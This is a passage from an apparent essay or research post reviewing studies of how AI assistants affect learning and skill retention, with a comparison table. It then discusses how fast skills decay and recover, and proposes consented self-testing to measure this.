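These results agree with those from the guided tutor in Turkey and the simulator studies of Proximal State Nudging, where much of the difference in outcomes also came from how the help was designed. They don't show that ordinary assistants are harmless, since most people use assistants that give the answer when asked.

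### Which quantities the studies measure

The studies differ in what they tested and for how long:

| Study | People and task | Time with AI | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Nearly 1,000 students in all groups; mathematics | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | Textbook and notes | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Same trial | Same | Textbook and notes | No measurable loss or gain on the exam |
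| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers; new library | Up to 35 minutes | Same tasks without AI | Quiz average 50%, against 67% |
| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | Logic puzzles | One phase between two unaided tests | People who didn't ask for AI | Those who asked did worse alone |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 354 recruited; fractions | 12 problems | No AI | Solved 57%, against 74% |
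| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 667 recruited; fractions | 11 problems | No AI | Solved 71%, against 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 201 recruited; reading | 5 problems | No AI | Solved 76%, against 89% |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 people, 18 in the last session; essays | Three sessions, within a four-month study | Search engine or no tools | Weaker connectivity and recall; no clear test of writing skill |
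| *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* | 274 people; mathematics | Practice with hints | No help or human hints | Gain of 17%, against 1.85% with no help |
| *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* | Four high school classes; English | Homework sessions | Ordinary homework | No loss; one group gained |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer-support staff | Ordinary work | Work before or without AI | Less experienced staff kept gains during outages |
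| Budzyń and colleagues, as Zhou reports | 19 experienced doctors; 1,443 colonoscopies | Three months | Same centers before AI | Unaided detection 22.4%, against 28.4% |

The earlier calculation needs three quantities from studies like these: how large the skill gap is, how fast people lose skill, and how fast they recover it.

The evidence is best for the *skill gap*. Heitzig and Potham's measure turns success rates into bits, so the gaps in these experiments can be roughly compared with the 2-bit gap in the worked example. If each score is treated as the chance of attaining any given goal, the difference between two groups is twice the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their scores. This gives about 0.2 and 0.8 bits for the fraction experiments, 0.5 for reading, 0.5 for the Turkish exam and 0.8 for the Trio quiz. The gap in the example is several times larger, which is plausible because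 the course lasted a week and the experimental sessions lasted minutes or hours. But no study in the table shows how such gaps grow with time. Ten sessions might produce ten times the gap, or the AI users might learn the essentials by the third.

The chess course mentioned earlier is better evidence on this point because it lasted 12 weeks. Students who could get help on request still improved, but more slowly, which left a large gap between the two groups.

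By the same conversion, GPT Base in Turkey raised students' power by about 1.1 bits on each practice problem and lowered it by about 0.5 bits on each exam problem. If work were like that, the open chatbot would leave a person with less total power only if she spent more than about two-thirds of her time without it. The guided tutor would be better than either the open chatbot or no AI, adding about 2.4 bits on each practice problem with almost no loss on the exam. These figures assume that the loss lasts exactly as long as the period they cover, but nobody measured how long it lasts.

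Among these experiments, only the colonoscopy study offers evidence of how fast people lose a skill, and it reports two averages instead of a curve over time. The detection rate fell by about a fifth of its starting value. If it kept falling by a fifth every three months, it would reach about 11% after a year. If the drop was a one-time adjustment to the tool, the rate would stay near 22%. Both possibilities fit the published numbers, but they imply very different values for keeping a skill in practice. The experiments on students and programmers can't show how fast skill fades, since their participants had little or no skill in the task to lose.

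None of the studies in the table measured how fast people relearn a skill, because none followed them through a period of renewed practice without AI. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect they found would last even a few hours. Yet in the worked example, whether the course was worth giving depends on whether the biologist needs 12 weeks or 25 to recover on her own.

These quantities are hard to measure at scale because of what *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the "stock–formation gap". In controlled experiments, researchers can observe people learning, but only a few people for a short time. AI companies' records cover enormous numbers of people, but they show people using skills they already have, not whether they are forming new ones. An assistant trying to estimate its own user's rates would face the same limit, because it sees her only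 when she is using it.

The assistant could get around this if the biologist agreed to write one program alone each month, without telling it in advance when or which one, and then let it see the result. A year of such tests would show whether her skill was fading and roughly how fast. She would have to stop using the assistant for a few weeks and keep testing herself to learn how fast she recovers. The Polish centers could run a similar test by switching off their detection tool for three months and recording whether the doctors' unaided rate climbed back toward 28%.
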